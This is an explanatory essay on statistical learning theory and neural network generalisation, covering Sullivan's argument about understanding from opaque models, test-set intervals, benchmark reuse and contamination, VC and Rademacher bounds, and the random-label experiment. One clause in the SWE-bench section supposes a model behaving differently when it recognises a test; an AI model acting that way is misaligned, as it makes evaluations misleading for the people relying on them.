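# Statistical learning theory and whether it explains why trained neural networks generalise

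## Sullivan's claim and the idea of generalisation

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical theory of when fitting a sample of data leads to accurate prediction. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) dates the theory to the late 1960s and describes it as purely theoretical until the 1990s, when researchers began to build practical algorithms on it. The theory's main subject is generalisation, or performing well on new data drawn from the same source as the training data. Neural networks often generalise well, even when they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and computer scientists disagree about how much of this success the theory explains.

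Philosophers of science ask the same question for a different reason. Medical researchers and other scientists now use neural networks whose inner workings they cannot follow. Whether they can use such a network to understand a disease may depend on what they know about why its predictions are reliable.

### Training, validation and testing

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image and passes these values through several layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

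Training starts from random weights and adjusts them automatically. The engineers feed in images with correct labels and measure how far the outputs are from the labels. Backpropagation then computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Stochastic gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in those directions and repeats the process many thousands of times, using a small random batch of images each time.

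The engineers also hold back two sets of labelled images, a validation set and a test set. They compare versions of the network on the validation set, for instance with more layers or longer training, and keep the one that scores best. Because they chose the network by this score, it tends to overstate how well the network does on new images. They therefore measure the chosen network again on the test set, which they did not use for training or selection.

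Suppose the data come from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label. Let f be the trained network, so that f(x) is the digit it assigns to image x, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the n training pairs.

- Training error: Rₙ(f) = (number of training pairs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n
- Population error, also called expected risk: R(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from D
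- Generalisation gap: R(f) − Rₙ(f)

Suppose the network misreads 60 of 60,000 training images, so its training error is 0.001. If it would misread 2% of all the digits the source could ever produce, its population error is 0.02, and the gap between the two is 0.019. Nobody can observe the population error directly, because even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A test set provides an estimate. For example, 200 mistakes on 10,000 fresh images suggest a population error of about 0.02. The training error is not a reliable estimate, because training adjusted the weights to make it small. Mitchell (1997), in *Evaluating Hypotheses*, says that error on the training set is optimistically biased, and that an unbiased estimate requires a sample chosen independently of the model.

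A small gap is not guaranteed. A program could store all 60,000 training images with their labels, return the stored label whenever one of them turns up again, and answer "0" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but if the ten digits are equally common, its population error would be about 0.9. *Inductive Inference*, a page of course notes, gives a smaller example with three rows of numbers x, y and z. The rule x + y = z fits all three rows, and so does a table that lists the three values of y and gives y = 1 for anything else. For x = 0 and z = 0, the rule gives y = 0 and the table gives y = 1, but nothing in the data supports the table's answer.

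### Sullivan's argument

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks whether scientists who adopt neural networks sacrifice understanding for accuracy. Many philosophers of science would expect so, because they hold that simple, idealised models provide more understanding than complex ones, such as networks with millions of weights. Sullivan disagrees. She distinguishes understanding how a model works from using the model to understand a phenomenon, and argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon even when much of the model is opaque to them. On her account, their understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

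Her simplest example is the factorial. A climate model might need 7!, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A recursive program reduces 7! to 7 × 6!, then 6! to 6 × 5!, and so on, and multiplies only when it reaches the end of the chain. An iterative program keeps a running product. Both return the same number, so a climatologist who does not know which one is running can explain a climate pattern just as well. Sullivan calls such a component an implementation black box, meaning that people know its function but not how the machine carries it out. Their ignorance would matter if the question were about the program itself. For example, someone who needs to inspect the calculation halfway through has a reason to prefer the iterative version.

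The economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation has a larger black box. Two kinds of coin, standing for two groups of people, are scattered on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest free square, and the process repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, although the rule requires only 30% of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. The modeller cannot predict which coins will move or in what order. According to Sullivan, this does not weaken the explanation, which concerns the overall pattern rather than the path of any one coin. Nor does it matter whether the model runs on a computer or a Go board.

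Evidence from outside the model matters much more. Schelling's model alone gives a how-possibly explanation, since it shows that individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation of segregation in real cities also requires evidence that such preferences drive where people move, and there was none when Schelling published the model. Tests by W. A. V. Clark in the early 1990s gave the model limited support. They reduced link uncertainty without adding to knowledge of how the model works. In Sullivan's view, the model could explain something about actual cities only because of this evidence.

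Sullivan concedes that a model can provide little understanding if people know only its inputs and outputs. Someone who knew only that scattered dots go into Schelling's model and clustered dots come out could hardly use it to explain segregation. She treats this as the highest level of black box. Below it are the unpredictable movements of Schelling's coins and, lower still, a multiplication routine that a programmer calls without looking inside. Background knowledge can make up for a lack of access in some cases, since a sealed box that computes factorials does not hinder anyone who already knows what a factorial is. But her defence of neural networks requires that they are not black boxes at the highest level.

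The main test case is "deep patient", a network that researchers at Mount Sinai built to predict disease from electronic medical records. Sullivan reports that they trained it on more than 700,000 patients and analysed its predictions for 76,214 of them, covering 78 conditions from severe diabetes to schizophrenia. Predictive accuracy rose by 15%. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, nevertheless said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

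In Sullivan's analysis of the remark, the builders know how to construct and train such a network and how to change it intelligently when it performs badly, but they do not know why training settled on particular weights for particular items in the records. She credits modellers with "a wealth of knowledge and research" about how to build a model that generalises, and concludes that neither the training process nor the finished network is a black box at the highest level. In her view, this is enough for a how-possibly explanation, which shows how one model can predict many diseases from past records.

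A network can generalise to new patients without explaining why they fell ill. Deep patient did poorly at predicting diabetes without complications, though this should have been easy. Its builders suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of those tests did not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She counts this as link uncertainty, which clinical trials or longitudinal studies could reduce.

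To support the diagnosis, Sullivan compares deep patient with two networks she considers equally opaque. One detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The other infers sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Its builders took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, even though the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan attributes the wide difference in the understanding the three networks offer to the evidence linking each network to what it models.

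### What the high-level knowledge consists of

Sullivan's argument depends heavily on the claim that modellers know enough at a high level. Apart from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, Sullivan's support for this claim is statistical and fairly brief.

She begins with the inductive learning hypothesis, which is that a model that fits a sufficiently large set of training examples well will also fit new examples well. Her wording closely follows Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), which introduces the hypothesis in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. Mitchell presents it as an assumption. The only information available about the target function is its values on the training examples, so a learning algorithm can at best guarantee a good fit to those examples. Without further information, one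 assumes that the best fit to the observed data is also the best guess about the rest. Mitchell leaves the formal analysis to later chapters.

Read literally, the hypothesis is false. The program that memorises images fits every training set perfectly, but it fails on new images until the training set covers nearly everything the source produces. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what counts as "sufficiently large", which in turn depends on which functions the learner may choose from.

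In Mitchell's running example, the task is to predict on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes, such as sky, temperature and wind, give 96 possible days. If any division of those days into good and bad were allowed, there would be 2⁹⁶ candidates. Four training days would leave 2⁹² of them, and exactly half of these would classify any given one of the other 92 days as good, so the data would favour no prediction. Mitchell's learner considers only rules that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the others, such as "sunny and warm, with a strong wind". There are 973 such rules that differ in how they classify the days, and only six of them fit the four training days. All six predict that Aldo will enjoy any sunny, warm day with a strong wind.

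The four days can be used to predict Aldo's taste only because the candidates are restricted to 973 rules, and only if his taste follows a rule of that form. A network's hypothesis class, the set of all functions its architecture can compute with different weights, is enormously larger. We can know that a network fits its training data without knowing what plays the role for the network that this restriction plays for Aldo.

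The hypothesis also requires training and test examples to come independently from the same distribution, as *Classification (Categorization)*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, states. Extended to all later use of the model, this is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Sullivan's version is that training and test data should have a similar distribution. Modellers can usually arrange this by splitting one dataset at random, but the split doesn't ensure that the model will work for patients at another hospital, or on records that doctors start to keep in a new way. Matched training and test sets therefore support Sullivan's claim that a successful model can "generalize over the intended use cases" only if those cases come from the same source. In her melanoma example, the builders trained the network mostly on pictures of white skin, and it is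 unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan accepts this and says that the understanding it offers covers only part of the population.

Another ingredient is regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a model from fitting the quirks of its training sample. Sullivan's example is dropout, which is meant to do this by switching off a random selection of nodes or connections during training. Knowing when to use dropout takes expertise, but a modeller who uses it still has to look at the test score to find out how large the gap is. Sullivan remarks that dropout also makes the black box deeper, since the modeller does not know which parts of the network are active at a given step.

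Footnote 9 supports the statement that modellers rely on statistical assumptions and theories to make sure a model generalises. It cites Cristianini's *Are we there yet?* (2010) for the history and use of statistical methods. In that essay, based on keynote talks from 2008 and 2009, Cristianini reviews the statistical approach behind search engines, spam filters and machine translation and asks where its limits lie. The essay appeared six years before deep patient. Footnote 10 refers readers to Mitchell's textbook for statistical guidelines, "especially chapter 5", which covers how to estimate a model's error from an independent sample and how far off the estimate may be.

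Mitchell's methods are sound, but they fit awkwardly into Sullivan's argument. They use only a model's answers on fresh examples, so they would work equally well if nobody knew anything about the model but its inputs and outputs. That is the very case in which Sullivan doubts that understanding is possible. A good test score therefore cannot be what keeps deep patient from being a black box at the highest level. Knowledge of how the builders trained it might be, but for that part of the argument Sullivan offers only the inductive learning hypothesis and a body of good practice, with no result that explains why the practice works. Still, she needs to show only that modellers know something more than inputs and outputs, and they plainly do.

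The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart deny that this knowledge is enough to explain phenomena with neural networks. They argue that nobody yet knows why trained networks generalise as well as they do, and that this limits what scientists can explain with them.

### Three jobs for a statistical result

Before asking whether statistical results can settle the matter, it is necessary to separate three jobs that such a result might do.

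One is to certify a network's error, which means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, that its population error is below some figure. A hospital deciding whether to rely on deep patient's predictions wants such a certificate, and can use it without knowing why the error is below that figure.

Another task is to explain why networks of a certain kind generalise. The explanation must identify some feature of their architecture, training or data that keeps the gap small, and it should also account for cases in which the gap is large. An explanation that applied equally to the program that memorises images would be flawed.

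We still need to explain why this particular network generalises, and facts about all networks of its kind may not be enough. Two networks with the same architecture, training method and test score could rely on different information in the medical records, one on symptoms and the other on which tests a doctor had ordered.

Doing one of these jobs does not accomplish the others. A test score can certify a network without explaining anything. A theorem might show that most networks trained in a certain way have a small gap, but leave open whether deep patient is an exception. Close study of a single network might reveal what it relies on without showing why training tends to produce networks like it. A certificate may be enough for Sullivan's how-possibly explanation of disease prediction, because predictions that hold up on new patients show that prediction is possible. Explaining why people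 develop schizophrenia takes something more, which Sullivan would look for in evidence about the disease, and Räz and Beisbart would look for at least partly in the network.

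## What a score on unseen test data guarantees

The simplest result about population error, which Mitchell teaches in the chapter Sullivan cites, concerns how far a network's test error can be from its population error. It applies to a finished network and a test set its builders have not used. Suppose the network misreads 100 of 10,000 test images, a test error of 1%. How close to 1% is its population error?

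### From test errors to an interval

Let the test set contain m images that come independently from the distribution D, and let k be the number that the network f misreads. The engineers settle on f before they see these images, so each image works like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the share of errors in m tosses differs from that probability by ε or more:

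Pr( |k/m − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a short proof for coin tosses. With p standing for R(f), the first step is to bound the probability that k/m is p − ε or less. For any positive λ, this happens exactly when e^(−λk) is at least e^(−λm(p−ε)). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value. Because the tosses are independent, the average of e^(−λk) is a product of m identical factors, (pe^(−λ) + 1 − p)^m. Choosing the λ that makes the ratio smallest, and simplifying, gives an upper limit of e^(−2mε²). The same limit holds when k/m is too high, so the limit for both cases together is 2e^(−2mε²).

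To get an interval, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and with 10,000 images ε is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So, with 95% confidence, the population error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 1%. The 95% means that if the engineers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the population error.

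Mitchell uses a different formula, which approximates the distribution of coin tosses with a normal curve. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points either way. Hoeffding's interval is seven times as wide because the inequality has to hold for every error rate, including the worst case of 50%, where the number of errors varies much more than it does at 1%. Reaching a margin of 0.2 points with Hoeffding alone would take about 460,000 test images.

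If a network makes no errors on the test set, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the network never makes errors. Langford calls such results fundamentally misleading and recommends an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors on m test examples. The engineer goes through the possible error rates and discards any that would produce as few errors as observed, or as many, less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining rates form the interval. When each prediction is either right or wrong, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) also recommends always using the exact binomial bound.

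| Method, at 95% confidence | 100 errors in 10,000 | No errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 1.4% |
| Normal approximation | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact binomial | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0% to 0.04% |

None of these formulas includes the network's weights, architecture or training. A network with a billion weights gets the same interval as one with ten if both make 100 errors. The method also gives a valid interval for the program that memorises its training images, putting its population error within about 0.6 points of 90%. The derivation takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't explain why a network's rate is 1% rather than 90%.

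According to Langford, the only assumption that nobody can verify is that the examples are drawn independently from D. The builders must also commit to a network before they know anything about the test examples. The formula therefore doesn't apply to the training images, and computing bounds from training data requires further mathematics.

### Testing many models on the same images

Researchers rarely use a test set only once. For example, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

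Testing many networks does little harm if the engineers fix all of them in advance. For 1,000 networks, they can divide the accepted risk of 5% by 1,000 and calculate each interval at that stricter level. The chance that any of the intervals misses the true value is still at most 5%. With 10,000 images, Hoeffding's margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

Test scores become less reliable when earlier scores influence later models. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. By luck, each set scores slightly above or below 50%. They then reverse every set that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote across all the sets. The vote will get about 60% of the test questions right, but only about 50% of new questions. The stricter interval doesn't cover this final model, because they used the test scores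 to build it.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites Blum and Hardt's general form of this worst case, in which a designer can inflate the score by an amount of order √(i/N) after i rounds on N test examples. When i is much larger than N, the score may give no information about the model.

The evidence in 2014 suggested that honest researchers do something similar. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, where scores on the public leaderboard were frequently better than scores on data the organisers used only once. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later, larger comparison of about a hundred Kaggle contests found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the leaderboard.

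In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much accuracy is inflated by choosing a model's settings on the test set, which textbooks advise against. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, choosing by test score inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and the ranking of the eight architectures did not change. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same combination. On two smaller benchmarks, the inflation was between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

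These results are reassuring about a single search, but they don't show whether the same holds for a famous benchmark. Random search ignores earlier scores, whereas researchers study the winning models and build on them for years. Measuring the effect of this process requires new test images.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the larger collection from which the original images came, and two graduate students did the labelling that paid workers had done originally. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online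 marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to pick the ones that belonged to a given category. They then chose images so that the share of workers who picked each one matched the original set. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the original images, with a 95% interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, and 72.2% on the new ones. Chance can't explain such a large difference, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point.

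Recht and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed almost the same on the new images, and that the better models generally lost less accuracy. Each point of accuracy gained on the original images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so progress on the benchmarks was real. If years of tuning on the same test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores. One possible reason tuning did not have this effect is that researchers test only models that do well on the same training data, and such models make many of the same mistakes. They therefore offer far fewer chances to exploit luck than 1,000 sets of random answers.

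Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. To support this, they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original level on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the images that workers picked most often. All the images in these sets had correct labels. But the experiment does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount, since this would leave the ranking and the gains intact.

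A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why the new ImageNet images were harder. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the shares were noisy. Most of the Flickr photographs were less recognisable than the ImageNet ones, and those with a high share often had it by chance. The paper compares this to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that always land on heads, which look rigged but won't keep landing on heads. With 40 workers per image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

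Reuse of the test set can therefore explain at most a small part of the fall in accuracy on ImageNet. A difference between the two sets of photographs mattered more, even though researchers had carefully tried to make the sets identical. The original confidence interval, less than one point wide, did not account for this difference because it applied only to the distribution behind the original images, which nobody could specify exactly.

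### When the answers are in the training data

A language model may have trained on the test problems, because developers train these models on text and code from the public web, which also contains many benchmarks. In that case, the test set is not held out at all. This more basic problem, called contamination, can give the model the answers, whereas reusing a test set gives researchers one score at a time.

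The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original programmers' fixes are public. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

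OpenAI tested what GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall about each problem. It gave another of its models, GPT-5, the problem's description, fix and tests, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions did not reveal too much. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text word for word. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification number.

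This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the problems, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no estimate in percentage points.

The audit also found errors that push scores down. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted a solution only if it used a function name that wasn't in the problem description. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems that were hardest for models. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

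The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. For 500 problems, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of about 3.4 points either side. That interval accounts only for random variation in which problems were sampled, not for contamination or faulty tests. It also treats the problems as independent, although they come from only 12 projects.

OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete fix. OpenAI also wants experts to write more problems privately. Such problems would again meet the condition that the builders finish the model without knowledge of the test. The score would still apply only to tasks from the same source, and only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

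## Capacity bounds and the random-label experiment

A theorem relating training error to population error would be more useful than a test-set interval, because it would need no extra data and might show which feature of a learner keeps the generalisation gap small. But the test-set formula does not apply to training data, since training selects the network for its success on those examples.

Suppose a learner has ten training examples and chooses among 1,024 programs, each of which answers yes-or-no questions at random. Any given program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the learner picks that program, its training error is 0% and its population error is 50%. Hoeffding's formula with ten examples would put the population error between 0% and 43%, with 95% confidence. The formula holds for any single program chosen in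 advance, but not for this one, which the learner picked because it happened to get all ten examples right.

### Counting the candidates

The classical solution is to limit the gap between training error and population error for every function in the hypothesis class H at once, so that the limit also holds for whichever function the learner picks. This property is called uniform convergence. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) define it to mean that, for any margin ε and any accepted risk of failure δ, some number of training examples is enough to keep the gap within ε for every function in H, with at most a δ chance of failure, whatever distribution the data come from.

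For a finite class, the proof takes only one step beyond Hoeffding's inequality, which covers each function h separately:

Pr( |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up the right-hand side for all |H| functions gives:

Pr( some h in H has |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nε²)

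Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a ceiling on the gap:

ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The same reasoning gives the stricter intervals for testing many networks on one test set. For the 1,024 random programs, the ceiling rises from 43 to 73 percentage points, which is high enough to allow the winner's true error of 50%.

*NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, explains the intuition using false positives, which are functions that fit the training data but do not generalise. More candidates make a false positive more likely, and more data make it less likely. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because the formula contains only the logarithm of |H|. In Mitchell's example of Aldo and his water sport, a single rule chosen in advance and checked on 1,000 independently drawn days has a margin of 4.3 percentage points. Letting the learner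 choose from all 973 rules raises it to 7.3. With Mitchell's four training days, however, the same choice gives a margin of 115 points, which makes the bound vacuous because two error rates cannot differ by more than 100.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the individual functions are like. A list of 973 arbitrary lookup tables would get the same guarantee as Mitchell's 973 simple rules, provided someone drew up the list before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise that the simplicity that strengthens the guarantee is that of the class as a whole, not of its individual members.

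For a neural network the number of candidates is enormous. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the network has about 52.8 million bits, and therefore at most 2^52,780,864 different settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training images, the ceiling is:

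ε = √( 36,600,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 19

An upper bound of 19 is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't help enough, since even at one bit per weight the bound would be 3.4. With 32-bit weights, lowering the bound to 0.1 would require about 1.8 billion images.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The finite-class bound overstates the chance of a misleading training set. Many settings of the weights produce nearly identical functions, which are misleading on nearly the same training sets, so adding up their probabilities counts those training sets many times. The bound also does not apply to infinite classes, such as the set of all straight lines. A better measure of capacity would count the different sets of outputs that functions in the class can produce on the data.

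Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a square, and the shopper draws a straight line to separate the good mangoes from the bad. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled good or bad in eight ways. The class of straight lines can produce every possible labelling of these points, so it is said to shatter them. It cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

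The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane. Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows much more slowly than the total number possible. A class with VC dimension 3 can label 1,000 points in at most about 167 million ways, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰¹). This limit leads to a bound on the generalisation gap. For VC dimension d and n training examples, the bound is of order √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only finitely many labellings matter, and then applies the union bound to them.

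In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class of yes-or-no classifiers has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this the fundamental result of the theory. By this criterion, the number of weights is an unreliable measure of capacity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

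Neural networks do gain capacity as they gain weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs, where d is now the number of values in each input. The network uses d weights to turn each input into a different number, which places the n inputs in order along a line. Each of the n hidden nodes outputs zero until this number passes the node's threshold. The thresholds alternate with the inputs along the line, so only the first node is active at the first input, only the first two at the second, and so on. The first node's output weight can therefore set the answer for the first input, and each later node's output weight can correct the answer for its own input without changing any earlier answer.

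For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. The VC dimension of such a network is at least 50,000, so √(d/n), where d is again the VC dimension, is at least 1. The proof concerns a specially designed network and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training would find them.

Rademacher complexity comes closer to what training does. Take the n training images, discard their labels, and give each image a random label σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the function in H that matches these labels best. The Rademacher complexity is its score, averaged over all random labellings:

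Rad(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

If every h outputs +1 or −1, the score of a function equals 1 minus twice its error on the random labels. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because on average that function gets half of the random labels right. A class that can fit every labelling has a complexity of 1. For straight lines and 1,000 mangoes, it is at most about 0.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then satisfies:

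R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + Rad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the actual images, so a class may have low complexity on some inputs and high complexity on others. But if the complexity is 1, the bound on population error is at least 100%, which makes it vacuous however well the network fits its data. Training a network on random labels shows directly how close the complexity is to 1.

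### Networks trained on random labels

The puzzle of why large networks generalise is older than the random-label experiment. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and others in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. Their paper appeared online in November 2016 and won a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017.

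Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used it to train the small Inception, a small version of Alexnet, and two plain networks, one with one hidden layer and one with three, each layer having 512 nodes. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, whereas the plain networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. They trained the full-sized Inception v3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images.

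They then damaged the data in five ways:

- Partly corrupted labels: each label has a fixed probability of changing to a random category.
- Random labels: every image gets a random category.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images, in both the training and the test set.
- Random pixels: each image gets its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random numbers replace the pixels altogether.

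The networks, the training algorithm and its settings stayed the same. Random labels have no pattern to learn, since an image of a dog is as likely to be labelled "airplane" as "dog". The CIFAR-10 networks still fitted them perfectly or almost perfectly, and the convolutional networks also fitted the random pixels and pure noise. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, fitting the corrupted labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones.

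| Network on CIFAR-10 | Weights | True labels, regularised: test accuracy | True labels, unregularised: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
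| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four unregularised networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The networks trained on random labels had 10% test accuracy, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, Inception still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. It had therefore learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

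Inception v3 had a harder task on ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 possible labels. It still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, though its test accuracy was 0.11%. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so would probably have raised training accuracy to 100%.

A network that fits random labels can do more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on new images with real ones. In some settings the first stage helped the second. The paper attributes this to the weights aligning with the main directions in which the images vary, which doesn't require informative labels. The random-label networks had therefore learned something about the images, but nothing that would let them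 tell a dog from an airplane.

### What regularisation contributes

Classical theory allows a large class if something else limits the learner. In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, for example, the modeller divides a large class into smaller ones of increasing capacity, and the learner minimises the sum of the training error and a penalty that grows with capacity. Regularisation has a similar purpose, and Sullivan counts it among what modellers know about making networks generalise. Regularisation might therefore have explained why such large networks do well on true labels.

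Zhang and colleagues tested the common regularisation techniques of dropout, data augmentation and weight decay. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops, and weight decay penalises large weights. On CIFAR-10, removing augmentation and weight decay lowered the small Inception's test accuracy by 3.3 points and Alexnet's by about 5. Changing the architecture made a much larger difference, and the plain networks scored more than 20 points below Alexnet with or without regularisation.

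The effect on ImageNet was larger. Inception v3 scored 77.84% on test images with all three techniques and 59.80% with none. Augmentation alone gave 72.95%, so it accounted for most of the difference. Augmentation gives the network information about photographs, for instance that a cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog, so its success provides little evidence about capacity.

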